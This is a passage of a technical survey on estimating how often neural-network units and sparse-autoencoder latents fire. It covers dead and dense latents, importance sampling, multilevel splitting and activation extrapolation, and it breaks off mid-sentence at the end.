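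Their explanation starts before training. Let μ be the mean activation vector and σ the vector of standard deviations, one for each coordinate. The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ compares the size of the mean with the spread around it. At the start, each latent has a random encoder direction w of length 1 and no bias, so its value before the ReLU is

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ).

The first term, the shift, is the same on every input, while the second, the signal, varies. If the shift is very negative, the signal may never be large enough to make the latent fire.

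In d dimensions, the dot product of a random unit vector and a fixed vector is roughly normal, with a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by √d. The shift therefore has standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d across latents. The signal of a typical latent has standard deviation ‖σ‖/√d across inputs, and the derivation assumes this signal is normal too.

A latent with shift −t fires when its signal exceeds t. This has probability 1 − Φ(t√d/‖σ‖), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Simon and colleagues treat the latent as dead if the expected number of firings in N inputs is less than 1, which means that its firing rate is below 1/N. That happens when t is more than C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) standard deviations of the signal. The share of latents with a shift that low is

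Φ(−C‖σ‖/‖μ‖) = Φ(−C/γ).

The dimension d cancels, so the formula applies to models of any width, but the dead share still depends on the number of inputs sampled, N, through C. With γ = 2, a sample of 10,000 inputs gives C = 3.72 and a dead share of Φ(−1.86), or 3.1%. A million inputs give C = 4.75 and a dead share of 0.9%. An autoencoder with 8,192 latents would therefore have about 258 dead latents on the smaller sample and 72 on the larger one, with the same weights.

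| γ | Predicted dead, N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 32% | 30% | 28% |
| 15 | 40% | 39% | 38% |

Simon and colleagues call the predictions insensitive to N, which is fair for the severe cases they care most about but not when γ is small. Under the formula's assumptions, no latent has a rate of exactly zero, so the share of dead latents falls towards zero as N grows. It can fall extremely slowly. At γ = 15, 32% of latents would still be silent on a trillion inputs.

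The same argument predicts the whole density histogram before training. Since "dead" here means a rate below 1/N, replacing 1/N with any rate r shows that a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(r)/γ) of latents fire less often than r. At γ = 1, all rates between 0 and 1 are equally common. As γ rises above 1, more latents fire either almost never or almost always.

To avoid being dead, a latent in a top-k autoencoder must also be among the k largest of n on at least one input. When γ is large, nearly the same k latents are selected on every input, and the predicted share of dead latents becomes Φ(t_k − C/γ), with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). For k = 64, n = 8,192 and N = 100,000, this formula gives 98% at γ = 15, which is roughly the value for AlphaFold3, where the measured share before training was also 98%. For ESM3, with γ of about 8 at the layer used in most of the tests, the formula gives 97%, but the measured share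 was 83%.

The wider test covered 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 when "dead" meant never getting above zero and 0.89 when it meant never reaching the top k. So γ puts layers in roughly the right order, but this doesn't show that it predicts the share itself. Layers of the same model are also not independent tests. The result depends on rescaling each token's activations to a common size before computing γ. Without this step, the correlation within one vision model was −0.61. Rescaling is reasonable, since multiplying all of a token's activations by a positive number doesn't change which latents fire at initialisation.

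The formula tends to predict too many dead latents because real signals can have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The largest of 100,000 normal draws is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. In layer 29 of ESM3, the median maximum over 5,000 random directions was 8.0 standard deviations. A latent there with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead according to the formula, but a few extreme inputs make it fire. Some layers of ESM3 and a related model had 5 to 15% fewer latents stuck below zero than predicted, while layers with nearly normal tails matched the prediction to within 1%.

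The best evidence for the explanation comes from removing the shift. Subtracting μ from every activation (mean-centering) reduced the share of latents that were dead before training from 83% to near zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Mean-centering failed on one genomic model, Evo1, where 73% of latents remained dead. In Evo1's activations, 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions can reach the top k.

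Training alone revives dead latents slowly. A dead latent receives no gradient, so it can revive only when other parameters change. A latent stuck below zero stays dead until the autoencoder's bias learns the mean, and in synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The number of dead latents is therefore weak evidence of how many features the model has. On ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

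### Dense latents

Dense latents, with firing rates above 10%, are at the other end of the histogram. They look like a training failure because training aims for sparse activity, and some researchers have added penalties to get rid of them. Sun and colleagues tested this view by changing the activations but not the training method. They took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, removed that subspace from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they repeated this with an equal number of non-dense latents.

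Removing the dense subspace left the new autoencoder with far fewer dense latents than the original or the control, at sizes of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Training for longer didn't remove dense latents; their number leveled off within about 100,000 steps.

Something in the activations leads autoencoders to learn dense latents, but a dense latent doesn't necessarily represent a single feature that the model uses all the time. Sun and colleagues accept that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also point out that dense latents fire together so often that a group of them could span the right subspace while pointing in the wrong directions within it. An individual latent's firing rate would then depend partly on how the autoencoder divided the subspace.

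Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues multiplied the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. The score is near 1 when the encoder directions are nearly opposite and the decoder directions are too. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with a score above 0.9. It may make more sense to read a pair's firing rates together, as the shares of tokens on which one quantity is clearly positive or clearly negative.

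Some dense latents have a recognisable role, such as tracking the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, or separating nouns, verbs and other content words from other words. In layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents raise or lower the probability that the next token starts with a particular letter. The listed examples for single letters fire on 11 to 16% of tokens, while those for two-letter combinations such as "BR" fire on 0.6%.

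Other dense latents, in the middle layers, seem to track the current topic of a document. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these directions and had a second model judge which of the latent's earlier passages the continuation resembled. For the best-performing pairs, 2 to 5% of the judgements were unclear when the passages came from the same document, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other documents. If these latents change meaning between documents, a firing rate over a whole corpus adds together occurrences of unrelated topics. The roles that Sun and colleagues identified together cover less than half of the dense latents.

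### Whether a latent fires when its feature is present

People often measure a latent's firing rate to learn how common some feature is, but language models provide no independent record of the feature to check against. SynthSAEBench does, since its artificial features have known firing probabilities, between 0.0005 and 0.4. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and score it as a detector of that feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

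The best type of autoencoder reached a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes, which learn from the correct labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The benchmark is an easy case because every feature is a direction in activation space by design.

These scores limit how far the two rates can differ. The latent's rate times its precision and the feature's rate times the recall both equal the share of inputs on which the two fire together. Therefore

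latent's rate = feature's rate × recall / precision.

For a latent with an F1 of 0.88, the ratio of its firing rate to the feature's rate must lie between 0.79 and 1.27. The ratio is exactly 1 when precision and recall are both 0.88, but the latent then misses 12% of the feature's occurrences and fires falsely an equal number of times. A correct rate therefore doesn't prove that the latent fires on the right inputs. Since 0.88 is an average, some latents will be further off.

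The ratio also depends on how many latents the autoencoder may use per input, which ranged from 15 to 45 in the experiments. Allowing more latents increased recall and lowered precision, and both changes raise the latent's rate relative to the feature's. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can therefore give different rates for the same feature just because this setting differs.

### Firing rate and interpretability

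In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied latents in MAIRA-2, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. They tested whether rare latents are specific and easy to describe and common ones vague. They measured the firing rates of 16,384 latents on 500,000 token positions. For nearly all of the latents, GPT-4o wrote a short description from examples and then used it to predict whether the latent would be active on new ones. The F1 of these predictions was the measure of interpretability.

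Bouzid and colleagues observed no correlation between firing rate and interpretability, but gave no coefficient. Two extreme cases do fit the expectation that rarer latents are more interpretable. A latent described as "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm" fired on 159 of the 500,000 positions, a little less often than the 8-of-20 unit, and scored 0.97. Another fired on 99.3% of positions and scored 0.40. But only 1.8% of all latents scored above 0.75 and 46% scored below 0.5, so most rare latents can't have had clear descriptions. The training run also used one setting in reverse order by mistake, which appears to have reduced interpretability slightly.

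*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests the opposite. An early comparison in that study of a protein-structure model happened to select latents from a high-frequency band, and almost none had a clear interpretation. The relationship may well differ between models, and the two studies also scored interpretability differently.

A description can score highly and still give a poor estimate of how often its latent fires. Bouzid and colleagues scored descriptions on roughly equal numbers of strong firings and silent positions, but the hemidiaphragm latent is silent at more than 99.9% of positions in the data. If its description were right on 97% of firings and 97% of silent positions, it would have an F1 of 0.97 on a balanced set. Over all 500,000 positions, however, the description would apply to about 15,000, some 95 times the latent's 159 firings.

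## Importance sampling and splitting for rare firings

When firings are rare, someone who can choose the inputs can do much better than plain random sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution under which firing is common, then corrects for the change in distribution. Multilevel splitting approaches the firing threshold in stages, keeping the inputs that come closest at each stage. Both methods have to find the inputs that make the component fire, and if they miss some, the estimate can look precise but be far too low.

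### Changing the distribution and correcting for it

Let D(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, and R(x) its probability under the distribution that supplies the draws, known as the proposal. An input that the proposal makes four times too common should count for a quarter, so each draw gets the weight w(x) = D(x)/R(x). The estimate is

q = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) g(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from R.

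The average of one term, summed over all possible inputs, is

Σ R(x) × [D(x)/R(x)] × g(x) = Σ D(x) g(x) = p.

R(x) cancels, so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal that gives some probability to every input that can fire the component. The variance does depend on the proposal:

Var(q) = (1/N) × [Σ D(x)² g(x)/R(x) − p²].

Dividing the bracket by p² gives the relative variance per draw, V. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate, is √(V/N). With R = D, V is (1 − p)/p, as in plain sampling. V would be zero if R were the input distribution restricted to firing inputs, because every weight would then equal p. Computing those weights requires knowing p, but a good proposal comes close to this distribution.

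For the 8-of-20 unit, the obvious proposal turns each feature on more often, say with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. An input with k features on then has weight 0.25^k × 1.5^(20−k), which is 0.00198 at k = 8 and falls by a factor of six with each additional feature.

| Probability of each feature | Draws that fire | Relative variance V | Draws for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (plain sampling) | 0.04% | 2,405 | 240,000 |
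| 0.2 | 3.2% | 34 | 3,400 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 3.2 | 320 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 99.998% | 8,500 | 850,000 |

At 0.4, importance sampling needs about 760 times fewer draws than plain sampling. At 0.8, it does worse than plain sampling even though nearly every draw fires the unit, so a high share of firing draws doesn't show that a proposal is good. Inputs with exactly 8 features on account for 86% of the firing rate, but the 0.8 proposal produces one only about once in 11,600 draws. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 92% chance of containing none, and the estimate then misses most of the firing rate.

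### When the proposal misses a way of firing

A component may fire for several unrelated reasons. For example, a unit might fire when at least 8 of the 20 features in either of two separate groups are on. If each feature is on with probability 0.1, as before, the unit's firing rate is 8.3 in 10,000, half from each group. Suppose the proposal raises the probability to 0.4 for features in the first group only.

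In 1,200 draws, there is a 61% chance that no input fires the unit through the second group. An input that does usually has so many features on in the first group that its weight is negligible. Most runs therefore give an estimate of about 4.2 in 10,000 with a standard error of about 5%. This is half the true rate, which lies far outside the error bar.

The estimator is still unbiased, because very rare draws with weights of up to 3,325 make up the missing half. The true relative variance is about 350,000, nearly 300 times that of plain sampling, but the variance computed from a typical sample does not reveal this. One remedy is to take half the draws from a proposal that raises the first group and half from one that raises the second, and to use the mixture's probability as R(x), which keeps V at or below 3.2.

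Building the mixture requires knowing all the ways of firing. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, find them systematically for ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs. An optimiser finds the most probable input that takes the output past its threshold, excludes the half-space beyond that point, and searches the remainder, repeating until no such input is left. The proposal is a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each point found. Bai and colleagues prove that V grows at most polynomially as the threshold rises, while the number of samples that plain sampling needs grows exponentially. But each search is an exact optimisation over the whole network, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

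### Searching over token sequences

Language models take discrete tokens, and it is hard to guess which ones to sample more often. Wu and Hilton built two methods that use the model's gradients to find these tokens. They estimate the probability that a chosen token gets the highest logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token). The same algorithms apply to a component if its value before thresholding, M(x), replaces the logit.

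The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), keeps the token positions independent but changes the probabilities at each one. Position i draws token v with probability proportional to

Dᵢ(v) × exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where Dᵢ(v) is the token's original probability, sᵢ(v) is a score and T is a temperature. The score is the average gradient of M with respect to having token v at position i, which estimates how much that token would raise M. The scores depend on the proposal and the proposal on the scores, so the method refines them together:

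1. Set all scores to zero, which makes the proposal equal to D.
2. Draw a batch of 256 inputs and compute the weighted estimate from them.
3. Average the gradients over the batch and blend them into a running average that favours recent batches.
4. Rebuild the proposal from the new scores and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the average of the 256 batch estimates. Each batch's proposal is fixed before its samples are drawn, so adapting the proposal between batches introduces no bias.

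For the 8-of-20 unit, turning a feature on always raises M by 1, and ITGIS arrives at the 0.4 proposal if T is 0.56. At T = 0.2, the lowest temperature Wu and Hilton tried, it would turn each feature on with probability 0.94, which is far too high. They chose T using tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, for which they could check the answers, and then used the same T for rarer tokens. The best temperature for a rarer event may be different.

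ITGIS cannot represent interactions between positions. If M is high only when the last two tokens are the same, a proposal that samples each position independently cannot favour matching pairs in general. It can make one particular token likely in both positions, but it then rarely samples the other matching pairs.

Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) removes this restriction by scoring the input as a whole:

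R(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(M(x)/T).

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk that visits inputs in the right proportions in the long run. At each step it picks a random position and uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token. It accepts the new input x′ with probability min(1, r), where

r = [R(x′) × φ(x | x′)] / [R(x) × φ(x′ | x)],

and φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x. If it rejects x′, it records x again. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks in parallel, discarded the first 1,024 steps of each and kept the next 2,048, which gave 65,536 inputs.

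The walk doesn't need the constant that makes R sum to 1, because it cancels in r. The weights do need it, and MHIS estimates it from the same inputs, so the final estimate becomes a ratio:

q = Σ g(xᵢ) exp(−M(xᵢ)/T) / Σ exp(−M(xᵢ)/T).

Wu and Hilton report that how they estimated the constant made little difference and that most of the error came from other steps. The choice of estimate would matter a great deal on the 8-of-20 unit. With T set to give the 0.4 proposal, V rises from 3.2 to about 590, even if the draws are independent, because the denominator depends mostly on inputs with few features on, which are rare under that proposal. A milder proposal of 0.25 reduces V to about 22.

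Both methods require the probability of each input under D. ITGIS weights each sample by D(x)/R(x), and MHIS uses the ratio D(x′)/D(x) to decide whether to accept a step. These probabilities are easy to compute for Wu and Hilton's artificial distributions, where the probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities. A web corpus has no such formula. A researcher could define D as the output distribution of a generative model, as Wu and Hilton suggest, but the result would be the firing rate on that model's text rather than on the corpus.

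### Reaching the threshold in stages

Multilevel splitting avoids the need to design a proposal. It requires a score s(x) that shows how close an input is to firing the component, such as the value before thresholding. With rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, where L_K is the firing threshold,

p = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even when the product is tiny. The difficulty is to sample inputs that have already passed a level. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, appear to have been the first to apply the method to neural networks. Their adaptive version works as follows:

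1. Draw N inputs from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth of the inputs reach, or at the firing threshold if that is lower.
3. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of inputs at or above the level.
4. Discard the inputs below the level and replace them with copies of randomly chosen survivors.
5. Move every input by a series of Metropolis-Hastings steps that follow D but reject any change that takes the score below the level. This separates the copies.
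6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches the threshold.

On the 8-of-20 unit, with the number of features on as the score, this rule picks levels of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The five factors are 0.133, 0.325, 0.261, 0.212 and 0.174, and their product is 0.0004156. With 2,000 independent inputs at each level, or 10,000 in all, the standard error is about 10%. For the same standard error, plain sampling needs 24 times as many inputs, and the best proposal in the table needs about a thirtieth as many. In practice, step 5 multiplies the computation by the number of Metropolis-Hastings steps, and like MHIS it needs the ratio D(x′)/D(x).

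Splitting's advantage over plain sampling grows quickly as the firing rate p falls. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) shows that, for large samples, the computation needed grows roughly with (ln p)² instead of 1/p. For a rate of one in a billion and a 10% standard error, the paper's formula gives about 45,000 draws, not counting the computation for sorting, while plain sampling would need 100 billion.

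### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

That analysis also proves that adaptive splitting is unbiased for any number of inputs under two conditions, one of which is that the sampler can draw independent inputs from exactly the right conditional distribution at each level. Metropolis-Hastings steps only approximate this, and the resulting bias disappears only as the number of steps grows. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) proves that the estimate converges as the number of inputs grows, but says that there are very few theoretical results outside the idealised case.

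The second condition is that scores vary continuously, so that no two inputs tie. Features that are only on or off violate it. One common version of splitting removes the lowest-scoring input, replaces it with one that scores higher, and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N each time. If r inputs tie for the lowest score, removing them all multiplies the estimate by (1 − 1/N)^r instead of the correct 1 − r/N. On the 8-of-20 unit, this error makes the estimate converge to 0.0109 for large N, 26 times the true rate. Walter (2015) proves in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* that counting the ties and using 1 − r/N makes the estimate unbiased again.

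The version Webb and colleagues use already counts the inputs at or above each level, but ties can still stall it. If a unit needed 12 of the 20 features, only 8% of the inputs with at least 11 on would reach the threshold. The top-tenth rule would then set the next level at 11 again.

The first condition is easier to meet when a random process generates the inputs step by step. For such inputs, the algorithm in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) copies a successful path up to the point where it passed the level and generates the rest afresh. Its estimate is unbiased for any choice of score. A language model generates text this way when it samples one token at a time. To estimate how often a component fires somewhere in such text, the score could be the component's highest value so far. This would require neither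 Metropolis-Hastings steps nor sequence probabilities.

A poor score still raises the variance. Most runs may give estimates that are too low while a few very high ones balance the average, which looks like bias in any small set of runs. The 2015 paper found that confidence intervals from different scores may not overlap when there are too few runs, and it recommends comparing results across scores as a check.

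### Splitting on trained networks

Webb and colleagues estimated how often a network's output violates a stated property, which is the same problem as estimating how often a component fires. They first used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal methods had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and returned zero for the other 328, while plain sampling with 10 billion samples missed 8 of the 172. Splitting took about three seconds per property and plain sampling took about three minutes, though a much smaller plain sample would have been enough for the common violations.

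The image tests estimated how often a random change to the pixels, within a set limit, changes the predicted class. On networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), each splitting estimate took a few minutes, while plain sampling with 5 billion inputs took about twenty minutes. On MNIST, 250 Metropolis-Hastings steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more steps. The largest network had about 2 million parameters, and only 300 inputs fit in memory at a time. Splitting still agreed with plain sampling on this network, and took 5 to 15 minutes where plain sampling took an hour.

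Webb and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling only for events common enough for plain sampling to measure, which for the collision network meant rates above about 3 in 10 million. Below that, the evidence is that 30 repeated runs gave nearly the same answer, but repeated runs can agree and still all miss the same region, as the two-group unit shows. The choice of level also affected accuracy, since keeping the top half of the inputs at each stage instead of the top tenth biased some of the estimates for rarer events.

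*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later moved splitting from inputs to a language model's activations, which can be changed continuously and by small amounts.

### Triggers with no partial progress

A unit might fire only when eight particular features are all on, which happens once in 100 million inputs. If its value before thresholding counts how many of the eight are on, importance sampling can make those features more likely to be on, and splitting can move toward firing by selecting inputs with higher and higher counts. If the value stays the same until all eight are on, as in a password check, all inputs that don't make the unit fire have the same score. Splitting then has no intermediate level to aim for, and the gradient is zero, so ITGIS keeps drawing from D. An earlier unit that responds to some of the eight features could provide a better score,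 if the network has one and someone can find it.

Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, so a method that has to find one will estimate its probability as zero, but treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate.

Observing no firings is also weaker evidence of a low rate with these methods than with plain sampling. If the part fires on none of N inputs drawn from D, the rate is bounded at 3/N, but the same result with another proposal may give no information about inputs that the proposal rarely or never produces. Taking a tenth of the draws from D itself is an easy safeguard. It caps every weight at 10, so N draws without a firing bound the rate at 30/N.

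### Estimating the whole distribution of a value

Flat-histogram sampling estimates how often a value falls in every part of its range, which gives the firing rate at every threshold in one run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, adapted a method of this kind from physics to neural networks. It divides the output range into bins and keeps a running estimate S of the logarithm of the number of inputs in each. A walk over inputs accepts a move from x to x′ with probability

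min(1, exp(S(x) − S(x′)) × φ(x | x′)/φ(x′ | x)),

where S(x) is the estimate for the bin that x falls in. The walk therefore favours bins that have seemed rare so far. Each visit adds a fixed amount to S for that bin, which makes the bin less attractive. Once the walk has visited all bins about equally often, the algorithm halves the amount and starts counting visits again. The firing rate is the sum of exp(S) over the bins above the threshold, divided by the sum over all bins.

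This rate assumes that all possible inputs are equally likely. For the 8-of-20 unit, that assumption would give 87% instead of 0.04%. For another input distribution, the acceptance rule would need an extra factor of D(x′)/D(x).

Liu and colleagues checked the method on a network that classifies 5-by-5 black-and-white images, where they could run all 33.6 million inputs. The sampled histogram matched the exact one almost perfectly. On a network that separates full-size images of handwritten zeros from ones, the sampler covered logits from −55 to 18. The older version, which changes pixels at random, covered only −55 to −53 in 60 million steps, which took about ten days. Outputs near 18 were rarer than the most common ones by a factor of about e^5500, far too rare for plain sampling to confirm.

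They give no proof that the combined method converges. On ResNet-18, a larger network, the sampler hit a cliff near a logit of −33, so they had to sample the range above it separately. That run had not converged when they reported it, so they drew no conclusions about how rare the network's outputs were.

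## Extrapolating a firing rate from recorded activations

Importance sampling and splitting estimate zero if they never reach an input that fires the component. A third approach, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, doesn't need such an input. It runs the network on ordinary inputs, records an internal value each time, fits a probability distribution to the recordings, and calculates how much of that distribution lies beyond the threshold. The result depends on the shape of the fitted distribution where there are few or no recordings.

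Activations must be recorded before thresholding, because a ReLU outputs zero for every input that doesn't fire the component, however close the input came to firing it. In a top-k autoencoder, the cut-off changes from token to token, so the recorded value should be the margin by which a latent makes or misses the top k.

### Fitting a normal distribution

The simplest fit is a normal curve with the same mean and variance. For the 8-of-20 unit, the number of features on has mean 20 × 0.1 = 2, variance 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 and standard deviation 1.34. The unit fires at 8 but not at 7, so the usual cut-off for a smooth curve is halfway between, at 7.5. That is 4.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds it with probability 2.07 in 100,000, which is a twentieth of the true rate.

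Choosing the cut-off also takes judgement. The estimate is too low by a factor of 4.3 with a cut-off of 7, where the neuron's weighted sum plus bias is zero, and by a factor of 107 with a cut-off of 8.

The normal fit fails because the number of active features is skewed. It can't fall below 0 but can rise far above 2, so its upper tail is longer than the normal curve's. More recordings won't correct this error. With 10,000 recordings, the normal estimate has a standard error of about 16%, compared with 49% for counting firings, but it is centred on the wrong firing rate.

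Another method fits only the upper tail. On average, 1.13% of inputs have at least 6 features on and 0.24% have at least 7, a ratio of 0.212. Assuming that each further feature multiplies the probability by this ratio gives the last column below.

| Features needed | True rate | Normal fit | Constant-ratio tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
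| 12 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The tail fit is 22% too high at 8 features and 18 times too high at 12, where the normal fit is about 80,000 times too low. But the tail fit uses little of the data, because only about 24 of 10,000 recordings reach 7. Its standard error at 8 features is therefore about 38%, which is not much better than counting.

### Heavy tails and mixtures

Suppose a component's value has mean 0 and variance 1, and the component fires above 5. Fitting a normal distribution gives an estimated rate of 2.9 in 10 million. If the values actually follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom (a bell curve with heavier tails), rescaled to the same variance, the true rate is 6.6 in 10,000, about 2,300 times higher. The mean and variance are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two distributions apart. Simon and colleagues found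 heavy tails in a trained network, the protein model ESM3.

The error can be even larger when the values come from a mixture of distributions. Suppose the value is normally distributed with variance 1, centered at 0 on most text and at 6 on legal documents, which make up 1 in 1,000 inputs. If the threshold is 6, the component fires on half the legal documents, or 5 inputs in 10,000. A single normal curve fitted to all the text gives a rate of about 2 in a billion. Fitting two curves would solve this only if the sample contains legal documents, and a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none.

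A normal fit can also overestimate the firing rate. A value that is −1 on half of inputs and +1 on the other half never exceeds 3, but a normal fit predicts that it does so on 0.13% of inputs.

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, reports that activations in small language models were highly non-Gaussian, especially when the inputs came from a small set. Attempts to carry a mean and covariance through the layers therefore performed poorly in these models.

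### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which avoids having to choose a curve. The target event is that a chosen token gets the highest logit. The recorded activation v is the vector that the model multiplies by its final matrix to produce the logits.

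1. Record v on n random inputs, and compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ.
2. Whiten the recordings: u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where A is a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ. Every coordinate of u then has variance 1, and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest u for which the target token wins, and let d be the unit vector in that direction. If u were normal, this would be the most probable activation that produces the token.
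4. Split each u into a part along the target direction, a = (d·u)d, and a remainder, b = u − a.
5. Pair every a with every b. The estimate is the share of the n² sums a + b for which the target token wins.

With 65,536 recordings there are 4.3 billion sums, but the algorithm doesn't have to list them. Each rival token excludes everything on one side of a flat boundary, so for a given b the winning values along d form a single interval. After the a parts are sorted once, a binary search counts how many fall in that interval. Nearly all the computation is in the n runs of the network, and the same recordings can be reused for every target token.

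The same idea works well on the 8-of-20 unit if the parts are its first ten and last ten features. Combining the first half of one recorded input with the second half of another gives a valid new input, because the features are independent. Reaching a 10% standard error then takes about 26,000 inputs instead of 240,000.

In a trained network, the parts may be dependent even after whitening, which removes only correlation, the linear form of dependence. Suppose both parts are zero on 99% of inputs, and on the remaining 1% each is +3 or −3, with independent random signs. The parts are uncorrelated, but they are always large together. If the component fires when their sum is 6, its true rate is 1% × 1/4, or 25 in 10,000. Recombination treats the two large values as independent and gives 0.5% × 0.5%, or 0.25 in 10,000, which is 100 times too low. If the parts were instead large on different inputs,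 the component would never fire, but recombination would still give 0.25 in 10,000.

The gain also depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton work this out for two independent standard normal variables, a and b. If the event requires a + b to be large, about p^(−1/2) recordings are enough to get a nonzero estimate, or 32,000 for a rate of one in a billion. If it requires a + 2b to be large, the number is p^(−5/9), or 100,000. If only a matters, recombination adds nothing and the number is 1/p, or a billion. In their models, the remainder has 511 dimensions and a has one, so the split can be close to even only if d is an unusually important direction.

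### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Wu and Hilton tested QLD on three transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Each model had activations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions over sequences of 21 to 34 tokens. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all such tokens if there were fewer than 256.

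Each method could run the model roughly 65,536 times per estimate, which is too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under plain sampling. The first baseline was therefore the best single constant. A second, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a normal curve to the gap between the target logit and the highest logit. The other two methods compared were ITGIS and MHIS, which use importance sampling.

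The loss was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is infinite when the estimate q is zero. Many estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first transformed every method's outputs x to ax^c + b. For each method and distribution, they chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on all tokens except the one being scored. The table shows the loss averaged over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
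|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The normal fit barely improved on the constant. QLD did better, but its advantage shrank in the larger models, and it had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution. A method that overestimated every token by a factor of about 22, or underestimated every token by a factor of 4.7, would have a loss of 2.16. On the four-layer model, QLD did little better than the constant for random hexadecimal characters (2.43 against 2.48) but much better for English words (1.57 against 2.70).

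When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more recordings, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the sampling methods. An uneven split would matter less with more recordings, so they attribute the plateau to the independence assumption. Wu also tried replacing one of the two parts with a normal distribution, which gives a nonzero estimate even when none of the n² sums reaches the target, but this performed worse.

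Despite the ranking, Wu and Hilton see a use for extrapolation in training. Lowering an importance-sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which is ordinary adversarial training. Extrapolation doesn't need bad inputs, so its estimate could be lowered in ways that adversarial training doesn't offer.

### Scoring an estimate of zero

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted curve because choosing a, b and c requires the true probabilities of the other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Leaving out one token prevents overfitting to it but doesn't remove this dependence. The constant b also turns every zero estimate into a plausible small number, which hides the main failure of the importance-sampling methods.

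Their replacement is a loss that stays finite at zero:

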